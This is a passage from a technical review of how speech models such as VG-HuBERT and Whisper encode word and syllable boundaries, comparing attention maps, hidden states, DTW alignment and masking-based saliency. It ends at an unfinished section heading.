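The two versions of VG-HuBERT matched captions to pictures about equally well, although their boundary F1 differed by 12 points. With 1,000 pictures to choose from, the version without the reset ranked the right one first for 30.4% of captions, and the version with the reset did so for 30.6%. A network can therefore do the task just as well without such word-like chunks. Peng and colleagues also found that word segmentation was best after about 40,000 training steps and then declined slightly, while matching kept improving. They suggest that the summary token was starting to skip words that did little to identify the picture.

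None of this shows whether the network that has the chunks relies on them. One could test this by blocking the summary token's attention to the frames in the chunks, then comparing the drop in matching accuracy with the drop from blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere.

*Keyword localisation in untranscribed speech using visually grounded speech models* (Olaleye, Oneață and Kamper, 2022) tested another speech network trained with images. The network detects written keywords in speech and has a separate set of attention weights for each keyword. When a keyword was known to be present, the largest weight fell inside it 46.0% of the time. Giving the network short pieces of the recording one at a time and choosing the piece with the highest score for the keyword was more accurate, locating it 57.3% of the time.

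Olaleye and colleagues also tried silencing one piece of the recording at a time and choosing the piece whose silencing lowered the score most. This comes closest to measuring what the output depends on in the full recording, but it located the keyword only 25.1% of the time. The network may partly infer a keyword from related words, since it sometimes picked out "surfer" when the keyword was "ocean". If VG-HuBERT does something similar, a chunk of attention on a word would not mean that the match depends mainly on that word.

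### Better boundaries from the hidden states

Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, ignored the attention maps and looked at the encoder's states. They marked a word boundary at each prominent peak of change between neighbouring frames, much as Yang and Tang later did for phones. The method involves no training, although they used labelled recordings to choose its settings. These are the results on the Buckeye corpus, a collection of conversational English:

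| Source of boundaries | Precision | Recall | F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG-HuBERT's attention | 36.2 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| VG-HuBERT's states | 36.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| HuBERT's states | 33.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |

The states have the higher F1, but the attention has the higher R-value, which penalises extra boundaries more heavily. Pasad and colleagues chose their settings to maximise F1, and their method placed about a third too many boundaries. Even so, VG-HuBERT's states had almost the same precision as its attention and found nearly 50% more true boundaries, so the additional boundaries they marked were about as reliable as the rest.

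HuBERT was not trained on images, and its attention did no better than chance on the captions, but its states scored within two points of VG-HuBERT's. This suggests that most of the boundary information was present before training with images, and that this training mainly changed where the summary token attends.

However, a precision of about a third is not strong evidence of word segmentation, because every word boundary is also a phone boundary. If words average three phones, a method that picked phone boundaries at random would be right a third of the time.

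*Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Using ten hours of speech with known word boundaries, the researchers found two dimensions of HuBERT's states in which the state moves roughly once around a circle during each word. Marking a boundary at the end of each loop gave an F1 of 64.3 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, compared with 43.9 for marking boundaries at peaks of change. On another part of LibriSpeech, the same procedure reached only 16.5 with an untrained HuBERT, so the high score doesn't come from the procedure alone. For longer words, the loops matched word boundaries better than the true syllable boundaries did, so they don't simply follow syllables. Because the researchers needed labels to find the two dimensions, the result shows that HuBERT's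 states contain information about word boundaries, but not that HuBERT uses it.

The states also did better than attention at locating syllables. Peng and colleagues computed the dot product between every pair of VG-HuBERT's states and divided the grid into blocks with high similarity inside and low similarity between them. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the edges of the blocks had an F1 of 60.3, compared with 45.5 for the attention chunks. Precision was nearly the same, but the blocks found 64% of the syllable boundaries and the chunks found only 37%. The states often had clear blocks even where the summary token had not attended to the speech. Part of this structure comes from the sound itself, since an older method that uses the rhythm of the signal and no trained network had an F1 of 57.6.

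A poor attention map doesn't show that segment information is absent, because the summary token's row shows only where that token gathers information, and the states can hold much more than it gathers.

A poor result from the states doesn't prove that the information is absent either. HuBERT's states scored only 45.1 for syllables with the block method. But *ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026) reached 72 on LibriSpeech by marking peaks in the length of the state vectors of WavLM, which also learned from audio alone. Marking peaks of change between neighbouring states in the same layer scored 64. The scores on LibriSpeech and on the captions aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 72 and 64 shows how much the result can depend on which property of the states a researcher measures.

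### Word identity near the middle of a word

Peng and Harwath also tested whether the chunks reveal which word they contain. They averaged the states in each chunk and sorted the averages into 4,096 clusters by similarity. A cluster counted as a word detector if it picked out some word with an F1 of at least 0.5. The version of VG-HuBERT that was best at finding word boundaries had 1,167 detectors, while HuBERT had 404.

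VG-HuBERT did worse at detecting words when the researchers replaced the chunks with segments cut at the true word boundaries, even though perfect boundaries should make the task easier. They had noticed that the chunks tend to lie near the middle of words, and they suggest that context mixing pushes information about a word's identity towards its centre. Averaging over the whole word would then dilute the informative frames with less informative ones from the edges.

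Pasad and colleagues' results partly support this. In all ten networks they studied, including those trained without images, the frames near the centre of the word were the most closely related to its identity. If identity is concentrated in the middle, training with images is not the cause. But the average over the whole word was as closely related to identity as the centre frame was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging harmfully dilutes the information. Results from a different test, of whether two recordings contained the same word, fitted the hypothesis better. For HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using the second quarter of the word worked better than using the whole word.

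Skipped words may also contribute to the odd result. Using the true boundaries adds the 29% of words that have no chunk, many of them probably short function words, and all the words must then fit into the same 4,096 clusters. Comparing the middle third of each true word with the whole word, using the same set of words, would separate the two explanations.

Word identity could also peak in the middle of a word without the encoder treating words as units, because Choi and colleagues found that each frame carries features of the neighbouring phones. In "cat", a frame from the vowel would carry features of all three sounds, while a frame from the first consonant would carry features of the end of the previous word instead of the "t".

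Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested whether the states contain only such short sequences. They subtracted from each frame's state the part that could be predicted from the current phoneme and its two neighbours. In HuBERT's ninth and tenth layers, a simple classifier then identified words of three to six phonemes less accurately than before, but still far more accurately than chance. The states must therefore carry information about a word beyond those three phonemes. Huo and Dunbar think this suggests that the encoders treat words as units, but acknowledge that the states might only combine sounds from a wider stretch of speech.

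## Reading word boundaries from a decoder's cross-attention

If the weight in the "pasta" row of a speech recogniser's cross-attention map is concentrated on one stretch of the recording, the speaker presumably said "pasta" there. Researchers have used such maps to estimate when words were spoken and to find words in unwritten languages. Their results range from about chance level to nearly as good as a standard alignment tool.

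### Attention as alignment in translation

The idea is older than the Transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent translation network so that the decoder could draw on every word of the source sentence. The paper shows attention maps for four English sentences and their French translations, three of them picked at random. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, because English and French mostly put words in the same order. Where the order differed, the weight fell on the source words with the matching meaning. For "European Economic Area", the weight in the row for *zone* fell on "Area", and in the next two rows it fell on "Economic" and then "European".

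Bahdanau and colleagues judged the match by eye. They also gave an example where a strict word-for-word match would be unhelpful. To translate "the" in "the man" as *l'*, the network has to use the next word, so the row for *l'* should cover both English words.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention maps with the output of fast-align, a statistical program that pairs the words of a sentence with those of its translation. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the largest attention weight matched fast-align's choice 72 to 78% of the time. From German to English, it matched 14.9% of the time. In the German-to-English map they printed, nearly all the attention was off by one word, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation for this.

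The order of the calculation may explain this. When a decoder is about to produce word i, its latest input is word i−1, so the row that researchers usually read for word i may still mostly represent the word before it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, read the next row instead, where word i is the input. For German and English, this lowered a Transformer's alignment error rate from 28.1% to 17.9%, level with the best standard program they tested. The layer also mattered, because when they averaged the maps of all layers, the same shift raised the error from 39.8% to 45.5%.

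This does not fully explain the German–English result, because the order of the calculation is the same in all six directions and only one was badly off. But it does show that the correct row is not obvious. In speech, reading the row for the wrong word would misplace a boundary by about a third of a second.

### Finding words in unwritten languages

Linguists who document an unwritten language often record sentences and collect translations into a widely spoken language. In *Unwritten Languages Demand Attention Too! Word Discovery with Encoder-Decoder Models*, Boito, Bérard and colleagues (2017) tried to find words from such pairs in Mboshi, a Bantu language of Congo-Brazzaville for which linguists had devised a spelling close to the sounds. They removed the spaces from 5,157 Mboshi sentences and trained a recurrent translation network on these sentences and their French translations. They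 then matched each Mboshi symbol to the French word with the most attention weight and counted neighbouring symbols that shared a French word as one Mboshi word.

The F1 score for finding whole words was much higher when the network translated French into Mboshi (18.6) than when it translated Mboshi into French (6.3).

Godard, Boito and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Word Segmentation from Speech with Attention*, used a separate program to turn recordings into strings of phone-like units. The network then translated French words into these units. The boundary F1 was 50.0 with the discovered units and 61.0 with the linguists' phones.

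Their study includes a baseline that most work on attention maps lacks. It assumes a perfectly diagonal map and divides the Mboshi units among the French words in proportion to each word's length. This baseline scored 46.6 with discovered units and 52.0 with true phones, only 3.4 and 9.0 points below the learned maps.

Later work on the same method gives further reasons for caution. In *Investigating Language Impact in Bilingual Approaches for Computational Language Documentation*, Boito, Villavicencio and Besacier (2020) segmented Bible sentences in eight languages, using each of the other languages in turn as the translation. The boundary F1 for English was 69.1 with French translations and 48.3 with Basque ones. On Basque, the method never scored above 38.4, while a statistical method that looks for recurring strings and uses no translations reached 81.0. The English phonemes were the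 same with every translation, so the boundaries partly reflect how the other language divides up the sentence.

In an earlier comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Word Discovery in Low-resource Settings*, Boito, Villavicencio and Besacier (2019) found that newer architectures did worse than a recurrent network. On Mboshi with French, the recurrent network scored 74.0, a convolutional one 68.2 and a Transformer 66.4. They suggest that the Transformer may spread the alignment over several heads.

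They also found that sharper maps, those with lower entropy, tended to have better boundaries. The correlation between entropy and boundary quality was −0.98 for recurrent networks and −0.66 for Transformers. Both figures combine easy and hard tasks, so they may mainly reflect that maps are sharper on easier tasks. They don't establish that the sharpest of several maps for one sentence has the best boundaries.

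### A failure with recorded speech

Sanabria, Tang and Goldwater (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Segmenting Words with Attention*, tested the method in a setting that should be easier. They replaced the translation with a transcript in the same language, so the words came in the order they were spoken. They trained small recurrent networks on 4.5 hours of Mboshi and measured the boundaries on the same recordings. At each step they gave the decoder the correct previous words instead of its own guesses (teacher forcing). They then repeated most of the experiments with 257 hours of English TED talks.

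| What the network reads and predicts | Mboshi F1 | English F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words, predicts phones | 93.5 | not tested |
| Reads phones, predicts words | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Reads a phone label for every frame, predicts words | 57.6 | 42.6 |
| Reads sound, predicts words | 13.4 | 21.2 |
| Better of two unsupervised methods (sound only) | 20.6 | 24.8 |

With sound as input, the maps did worse than a method that had no transcript, and hardly better than chance. A Mboshi word in these recordings lasts about half a second, and a boundary counts as correct within 30 milliseconds, so a randomly placed boundary would be correct about 12% of the time. In the English talks, where words are shorter, it would be correct about 17% of the time. Relative to these chance rates, using more than fifty times as much speech helped only a little. A deeper English network, with five layers instead of one,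 scored 19.9.

For the third row of the table, Sanabria and colleagues replaced each frame of sound with the label of the phone being spoken, which kept the length of the input and the duration of every phone. The score stayed almost as high as with plain phones, so long inputs are not the main difficulty. The networks apparently did not learn to treat different pronunciations of a phone as the same.

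Sanabria and colleagues trained the networks until their error on the training transcripts reached zero. A network can therefore produce the right words while its attention map shows almost nothing about when the speaker said them. It may have memorised the sentences, since teacher forcing supplies all the earlier words, which often identify the sentence. On new Mboshi recordings, without teacher forcing, the boundary score was similarly poor, at 15.4.

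### Why the direction matters

The softmax makes each output token's weights sum to 1, but it doesn't fix the total weight each input position receives. The two maps below are invented examples for the words "sea dog".

```
predicting phones from words

        sea    dog
S       0.9    0.1
EE      0.8    0.2
D       0.2    0.8
O       0.1    0.9
G       0.1    0.9

predicting words from phones

        S      EE     D      O      G
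sea     0.05   0.85   0.05   0.05   0.00
dog     0.00   0.05   0.05   0.05   0.85
```

In the first map, every phone has a row, so each phone has a word with the most weight. That word changes between EE and D, where the boundary belongs. In the second map, one informative phone is enough for each word, and the network can give the others almost no weight. This map does not show which word D and O belong to.

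Sanabria and colleagues extracted boundaries from maps of the second kind with a method they call segmental assignment. It cuts the input into consecutive segments, one for each word of the transcript, and places the cuts so that the segments cover as much of their words' weight as possible. In the example, a cut after EE covers 0.90 for "sea" and 0.95 for "dog", or 1.85 in total. A cut after D or after O would also cover 1.85, so the choice among the three is arbitrary.

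The method always returns the right number of segments, in the right order and without gaps, even if the map is completely flat. Its output is therefore not evidence that the map itself contained word times. Sanabria and colleagues also tried marking a word wherever the weight rose above one tuned threshold and fell below another, which lowered the phones-to-words score from 58.0 to 19.8. The opposite direction depended much less on the method, since matching each phone to the word with the highest weight, without fixing the number of segments, still gave 87.5.

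The task probably contributes too. A network that spells out phones needs information about the current word until its last phone and then about the next word, so shifting attention at the boundary is useful. This shift isn't needed when the network outputs whole words, because its encoder reads the phones in both directions, and through context mixing a single state can carry enough information to identify the whole word.

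The successful direction requires the written words as input, so it cannot segment a recording that nobody has transcribed. The researchers also divided the text into words before it entered the network, so the map only shows which phones go with which word.

### Timing words with Whisper

Four years later, Tang and two other colleagues obtained much better results from sound. Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, studied the medium-sized version of Whisper, whose decoder has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 cross-attention maps per recording. They did no further training. Their procedure has four steps:

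1. Whisper transcribes the recording as usual.
2. The researchers feed the transcript back to the decoder one character at a time. Whisper normally works with word pieces, and a common word such as "dark" is a single piece with a single row in the map. Spelled out, it has four rows.
3. They score all 384 maps for sharpness and average the ten with the highest scores.
4. Dynamic time warping assigns frames to the characters, and the frames of a word's characters give its start and end.

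Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches two sequences that run in the same order at different speeds. Suppose a recording has five frames and contains the words "go on", with these weights:

```
frame    1     2     3     4     5
go      0.4   0.3   0.0   0.1   0.2
on      0.0   0.1   0.4   0.4   0.1
```

Assigning each frame to the word with the larger weight would produce go, go, on, on, go, as if the speaker had returned to the first word. DTW allows only paths that keep the words in order. If "on" starts at frame 2, 3, 4 or 5, the weights along the path add up to 1.4, 1.6, 1.2 or 0.9 respectively. The highest total puts the boundary between frames 2 and 3, so frame 5 is assigned to "on" even though its weight for "go" is larger. DTW also lets neighbouring tokens share a frame, which can blur a boundary by one frame. Here, counting frame 2 for both words raises the total to 1.7.

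A real sentence has far too many paths to list, so DTW builds the best one step by step:

$$S_{i,j}=w_{i,j}+\max\left(S_{i,j-1},\;S_{i-1,j-1},\;S_{i-1,j}\right)$$

S_{i,j} is the highest total of any path that has reached token i at frame j. At each step, a path can stay on the same token in the next frame, move to the next token in the next frame, or move to the next token within the same frame. Yeh and colleagues set w_{i,j} to the average attention weight over the chosen heads, rescaled so that frames with little weight overall also count.

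Like segmental assignment, DTW gives every word a time and keeps the times in order. It cannot leave a pause unassigned. In *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026) use a related procedure that allows silence between words. They report that it improves on DTW.

Yeh and colleagues counted a word as correct if Whisper had recognised it and its end was within the tolerance. At 50 milliseconds, the F1 scores on TIMIT were:

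| Source of word times | Tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of heads in Whisper's own software | word pieces | 41.2 |
| All heads in the upper half of the decoder | word pieces | 64.0 |
| Best head for each recording, chosen with the true boundaries | word pieces | 76.0 |
| Ten sharpest heads for each recording | characters | 80.7 |
| Best head for each recording, chosen with the true boundaries | characters | 90.4 |
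| Montreal Forced Aligner | phones | 91.0 |

The Montreal Forced Aligner is a widely used tool that combines a pronunciation dictionary with a statistical model of each phone. At a tolerance of 100 milliseconds, the ten sharpest heads came closer to the aligner, scoring 94.7 against its 98.0. A tolerance of 50 milliseconds is not very strict. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study of the Buckeye corpus in which four human transcribers placed the same word boundary 26 milliseconds apart on average.

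The score rose from 41.2 to 80.7 after two changes, switching from word pieces to characters and selecting which heads to use. Switching to characters was not enough by itself, since averaging all 384 heads with characters gave only 42.4. When the researchers used the true boundaries to pick the best head, switching to characters raised the score by 14.4 points. They did not report a score for the ten sharpest heads with word pieces, so it is unclear how much characters help when the true boundaries are unknown.

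Characters do not help every model. When Zeyer and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3 on the Buckeye corpus with a fixed set of eight heads, characters raised the share of boundaries within 50 milliseconds from 69.1% to 75.2%. The average error also rose, from 49 to 57 milliseconds, so some boundaries were probably far off. In Voxtral, a speech model built around a language model, characters lowered the share from 65.5% to 46.0%.

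These scores are strong evidence that some of Whisper's heads track the position in the audio as the decoder writes the transcript. Accurate alignment does not show that those heads divide the speech into words. The transcript already marks which characters begin and end each word, so a head whose attention moved smoothly from sound to sound, with no jump at word boundaries, would give equally accurate word timings. Better evidence would be attention that stays on the whole word while the decoder spells it out and then jumps to the next.

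### Choosing among 384 heads

To find useful heads without knowing the boundaries, Yeh and colleagues give each map A the score

$$s(A)=\sum_{k}\lVert A_{k,\cdot}\rVert_2+\sum_{t}\lVert A_{\cdot,t}\rVert_2$$

The first sum runs over the rows, one per token, and the second over the columns, one per frame. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a row that sums to 1, it is highest when all the weight is on one frame. The columns are there to penalise maps in which several tokens use the same frames. With two tokens and four frames, the scores work out as follows:

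| Map | Rows | Columns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens attend equally to all frames | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Both tokens attend to the same single frame | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| First token attends to frame 2, second to frame 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| First token attends to frame 3, second to frame 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The score is low for flat maps and lower for vertical stripes than for sharp alignments, but it does not depend on the order of the frames or on whether they are the right ones. A head that always attended 200 milliseconds too late would score as well as an accurate one.

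This limitation shows in the results. The head with the highest score gave an F1 of only 35.2 on TIMIT and was not the best head for any recording. Averaging the top five heads gave 78.2, the top ten 80.7 and the top twenty 75.0. The best head was among the top ten in 77% of recordings. Sharpness thus narrows the choice of heads, and averaging reduces the influence of those that are sharp but wrong. Scoring by rows alone gave 80.5, so the column part of the score contributed little.

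The best head's score of 90.4 needs more care, because choosing the best of 384 heads by comparing them with the correct boundaries produces a high score even if none of them carries information about boundaries. A TIMIT sentence has about eight words of about 375 milliseconds each, so a mark placed at random is within 50 milliseconds of a given kind of boundary about 27% of the time. If all 384 heads placed their marks at random and independently, the best would still get about six of the eight words right, or 77%. That is as high as the 76.0 that Yeh and colleagues report for the best head with word pieces.

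But luck cannot explain the whole result. If all 384 heads were equally uninformative, wins would be spread evenly among them, and any 20 heads would win in about 5% of recordings. The 20 most frequent winners actually accounted for 95% of recordings with characters and 72% with word pieces. The ten sharpest heads also reached 80.7 without access to the answer. So the alignment is concentrated in a small group of heads, although 90.4 probably overstates how good any one of them is.

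Yeh and colleagues found no fixed set of heads that worked well everywhere, and they recommend choosing heads separately for each recording. Their method still did worse on recordings of meetings, scoring 61.9. It also worked on a larger Whisper model, with 78.9 on TIMIT, but scored only 35.4 on Canary-1B, a recogniser from Nvidia. Canary's encoder frames are 80 milliseconds apart, compared with 20 in Whisper, and its best head's score rose from 63.8 to 84.1 when the tolerance doubled to 100 milliseconds. The coarser frames therefore explain part of the low score, but even at 50 milliseconds the best head scored far higher than the averaged heads, so head selection also worked less well.

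Some other versions of Whisper have good alignment heads because their developers trained the heads to align. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) describes picking the ten heads that best fit TIMIT's true word times, then training their average attention to cover only each word's span. In such a model, boxes around words are part of the training target, so they are no evidence of what training on recognition alone would have produced.

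### Reconciling the two results

Sanabria and colleagues' networks scored near chance, while Whisper's best heads came close to a forced aligner. The studies differ in so many ways that no single difference clearly explains the gap.

The networks are very different in size. Sanabria and colleagues used one or a few recurrent layers with a single attention map, so they had no heads to choose from. If Whisper had only one map, equal to the average of all its heads, the result would have been about 42 instead of 81. But having several heads is not enough in itself, since small Transformers segmented worse than recurrent networks in the 2019 comparison on Mboshi.

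The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Whisper learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, which should have taught it to recognise the same phone in many voices, an ability the smaller networks seem to have lacked. In the 2021 study, going from 4.5 to 257 hours brought only a small gain, but the change also involved a different language and longer, less careful speech, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a thousand times as much data.

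The output tokens also differ. Sanabria and colleagues' decoders predicted whole words, and one informative frame may be enough to predict a word. Predicting characters gives the map several rows per word, which locate the word's edges better. Whisper was also trained on approximate times for longer stretches of speech, which it can output as special tokens. This may have led some heads to track time, though neither study examined this.

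Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since Sanabria and colleagues allowed an error of 30 milliseconds and Yeh and colleagues allowed 50. The recordings were also different. The exact size of the gap is therefore meaningless, but these differences cannot explain why one result was at chance level and the other was good.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would be to train a Whisper-style Transformer on the 257 hours of English talks, once with words and once with characters as output, and select heads the same way in both. Testing copies of a large model saved during training would show how much speech it needs before alignment heads appear. The easiest test would be to run Whisper on the TED recordings with a 30-millisecond tolerance, which would at least put the two results on the same scale.

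### Timing and dependence

Neither result shows that the output depends on the alignment. The small networks reproduced their training transcripts without an alignment, so a network can produce the right words without attending to the right moment. Yeh and colleagues did not switch off Whisper's alignment heads to test whether recognition got worse.

They compared attention with a saliency method. They computed the gradient of each token's score with respect to the encoder's final states, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change at each frame, and applied the same DTW to the result. This gave an F1 of 63.2 on TIMIT, well below the 80.7 of the selected heads. However, the gradient method was run with word pieces and the selected heads with characters. With word pieces, averaging the upper half of the decoder's heads gave 64.0, practically the same as the gradient method.

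Zeyer and colleagues compared the methods more closely by counting the boundaries each placed within 50 milliseconds of the correct position. In Whisper-large-v3 on TIMIT, selected attention heads placed 66.7% of boundaries correctly, while gradients with characters placed 57.8% when measured at the input. The gradients reached 76.9% when measured three quarters of the way up the encoder, the depth that worked best. The researchers used labelled recordings to choose the heads, so poor selection didn't lower the attention figure. Which method times words better therefore depends on where in the network one measures the gradient.

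A method can also time words less accurately because it picks up something else that matters. For example, a recogniser might rely on the sound of the article to choose between *livre* and *livres*, which sound alike. A saliency score that responded to the article would then time the noun poorly, while an attention head that stayed exactly on the noun would time it very well but miss the sound that decided the spelling.

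## Comparing cross-attention with what the output depends on

In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) masked parts of the input to speech models, recorded how much the predictions changed, and compared the results with cross-attention. Frames that received more cross-attention tended to affect the output more, but the correlations were mostly only between 0.5 and 0.6. The paper concludes that attention captures "only about 50% of input relevance", but that percentage doesn't follow from the correlations.

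Papi and colleagues trained a base speech recogniser on about 3,000 hours of English. They also studied two larger models, called small and large, which were trained on more than 150,000 hours of speech to transcribe and translate English and Italian. All three have an encoder with one frame per 40 milliseconds and a Transformer decoder. The test recordings come from debates in the European Parliament. If attention could replace masking, it would save a lot of computing time. Running the base model and extracting its attention took about two and a half minutes, while the masking took about 27 hours.

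### Masking the recording

The masking method comes from Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*. It works on the spectrogram, which here has 80 frequency bands and one column every 10 milliseconds:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy, at three levels of detail, with roughly 400 to 600 patches per second.
2. Mask each patch with a probability of one half, by setting its cells to the average energy of the recording.
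3. Give the model the masked recording together with the words it has already produced, and measure how much its prediction for the next token changes.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times. The score of a patch is the average change over all the maskings that included it.

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_{w}p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where p(w) is the probability of token w given the full recording and q(w) its probability given the masked one. If masking turns a 90:10 choice between two tokens into a 50:50 choice, D is 0.37. D is never negative, so a patch also scores high if removing it makes the model more certain.

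Suppose a token depends on a single patch, and masking that patch always gives a D of 2. That patch scores 2. Every other patch scores about 1, because half of the maskings that include it also include the important patch. Only the differences between scores are informative, and it takes many random maskings to measure them reliably.

The result is a map over time and frequency for each token, whereas a row of cross-attention covers only time. To compare them, Papi and colleagues kept the highest saliency score within each 40-millisecond step. On their development recordings, using the average score instead lowered the correlation with the base model's attention from 0.572 to 0.459.

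A second saliency map was made by masking the encoder's final states instead of the recording. Suppose a word depends on the sound at frame 10, but context mixing in the encoder has moved the relevant information to the state at frame 14. Masking the recording then highlights frame 10, while masking the states highlights frame 14, where the decoder has to attend. Attention should therefore correlate better with the second map, and the difference between its correlations with the two maps gives an estimate of how far the encoder has moved information.

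### How well the maps agree

For each recording, Papi and colleagues paired every cell of the attention map with the same cell of the saliency map and computed the Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 if the paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Single heads in the base model mostly did poorly, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging the maps of a layer's heads helped. The eight heads of layer 6 had correlations of 0.41 on average and 0.52 at best, but their averaged map reached 0.588, the highest for any layer. The heads may pick out different relevant frames, or averaging may cancel their independent errors.

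The next table gives the correlations after averaging over all heads and layers. Where there are two figures, the first is for the small model and the second for the large one.

| Task | With the recording | With the encoder states |
|---|---|---|
| English transcription, base model | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | 0.633, 0.621 | 0.706, 0.718 |
| English to Italian | 0.549, 0.551 | 0.659, 0.683 |
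| Italian transcription | 0.539, 0.544 | 0.594, 0.573 |
| Italian to English | 0.485, 0.492 | 0.519, 0.633 |

The correlation with the encoder states is higher in every case, by 0.03 to 0.18, and Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing. That is probably part of it, but the masking rates also differ. The saliency map for the recording comes from masking half of the patches, and the one for the encoder states comes from masking 70% of the states. On the development recordings, masking only 10% of the states gave a correlation of 0.543, slightly below the 0.572 for the recording. Papi and colleagues chose both settings by a separate quality score, not to produce a difference. But because the difference can change sign with the masking rate, it is at best a rough estimate of the effect of context mixing.

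Some of the agreement could arise because both kinds of map run roughly along a diagonal, since words and sounds mostly come in the same order. Comparing them with a map that gives each token an equal stretch of time, like the baseline Godard and colleagues used for Mboshi, would show how much. One translation suggests that the diagonal doesn't explain all of the agreement. The large model translated "cheap money" as *denaro a buon mercato*, which reverses the order, and both the attention map and the saliency maps followed the reversal. But in the same sentence, the attention for the first two Italian words puts a little weight on a stretch about three seconds into the recording, where neither saliency map shows any relevance.

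### What "half of the relevance" means

Papi and colleagues restate correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 as 49–63% of the total input relevance, and correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 as 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder states. A correlation is not itself a share, but its square is the share of variance that a straight-line prediction would account for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 25%, the best layer's 0.588 to 35%, and 0.75 to 56%.

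Shared variance isn't a share of causal influence either, as two invented rows of 100 frames show:

- The word depends on one frame only. Attention splits equally between that frame and an irrelevant one. The correlation is 0.70.
- The word depends equally on ten frames. Attention puts all its weight on one of the ten. The correlation is 0.30.

Half of the attention is wasted in the first case and none in the second, yet the correlation is more than twice as high in the first. The correlation also depends on the length of the recording. With 4 frames instead of 100, the correlation in the first case is 0.58, although the attention has the same fault.

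Measuring what share of the prediction depends on the frames that attention ranks highest requires an intervention. One could mask only those frames, measure the change in the prediction, and divide it by the change from masking the whole recording. If several frames carry the same information, the result would still depend on the order in which frames are masked.

### The deletion test

Papi and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use correlations, called the deletion metric. It uses a map to rank the parts of a recording by their importance for the whole sentence. It then blanks them out in steps of 5%, starting with the most important, and measures the word error rate, capped at 100%, after each step. The score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average error rate over all the steps. A high score means the map ranked the parts the recogniser needed near the top.

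The base model has an error rate of 9.5% on the intact recordings. If removing the first 5% already made every word wrong, the score would be about 98. If the error rate rose in a straight line to 100%, the score would be about 55. The actual scores were:

| Map used for the ranking | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, reduced to time | 52.9 |
| Saliency, time and frequency | 91.3 |

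We can learn little about attention from the large gap between 41.2 and 91.3, because the full map can be used to blank out part of every word, and a ranking of frames cannot. For example, a ten-second recording with 25 words has 80,000 cells, and 5% of them is 4,000, or 160 per word. That is enough to blank out ten frequency bands for 160 milliseconds in every word. But 5% of the 250 encoder frames is 12 or 13 frames, which can touch only about half of the words.

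The fair comparison is with the saliency map reduced to time, which beat attention by 11.7 points. Papi and colleagues report no score for deleting frames at random, so it's unclear how much better than chance either method is. Random deletion might do quite well, because scattered gaps would damage many words at once. The test also deletes parts of the recording, but attention weights are assigned to encoder states. Deleting those states instead would separate the effect of context mixing from other faults of attention.

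A good deletion score would not show that a map had found segments. The ranking combines all the tokens of a sentence, so swapping the rows of two words leaves it unchanged. A map that assigned every word to the wrong stretch of time could therefore score as well as a correct one. A test of segmentation would have to delete frames separately for each word and check that only the output for that word got worse.

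### Flaws in the reference

Saliency is itself an estimate, and Papi and colleagues call theirs a "silver" reference because they have no gold one. They defend it mainly by its high deletion scores. When Fucci and colleagues first tested the method, it scored 92.5, compared with 71.4 for masking single cells and 65.0 for covering the recording in noise except for a few random bubbles. They had used the deletion score to choose the number of patches and the masking rate, but they also tuned the two rival methods, so the ranking is informative. However, masking and deletion both set cells to the average energy, so a saliency method based on masking has an advantage in this test.

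Fucci and colleagues also compared the maps with word times from a forced aligner. Saliency was higher inside a word than outside it. The difference was statistically significant, but with a large number of words, even a small difference would be significant.

A later study, *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what the maps look like within words. It applied the method to TIMIT sentences and kept only the top 3% of cells. Nearly every frame of a vowel contained at least one of these cells. Coverage was lower during the closures of sounds like "p" and "t", when the lips or tongue block the air and there is little to hear. This is plausible, but it means that a saliency map can have gaps in the middle of a word. An attention row that covered the whole word evenly would score lower against such a map because it filled those gaps, even though it would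 be the better guide to where the word begins and ends.

Some tokens hardly depend on the sound. Fucci and colleagues found that the saliency for punctuation marks was scattered over the spectrogram, and so was the saliency for "years", which often follows a number and is easy to guess from it. Their method also produces a saliency map of the earlier output tokens, which can reveal such cases, but Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention only with the audio map. Every row of cross-attention sums to 1, so the total weight over the recording is the same for a comma as for any other token. Papi and colleagues also rescaled each token's saliency scores, which makes a faint map look as strong as a clear one. For these tokens, a low correlation between cross-attention and saliency isn't a fault of attention, since little in the recording affects them.

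### Weighting attention by the value vectors

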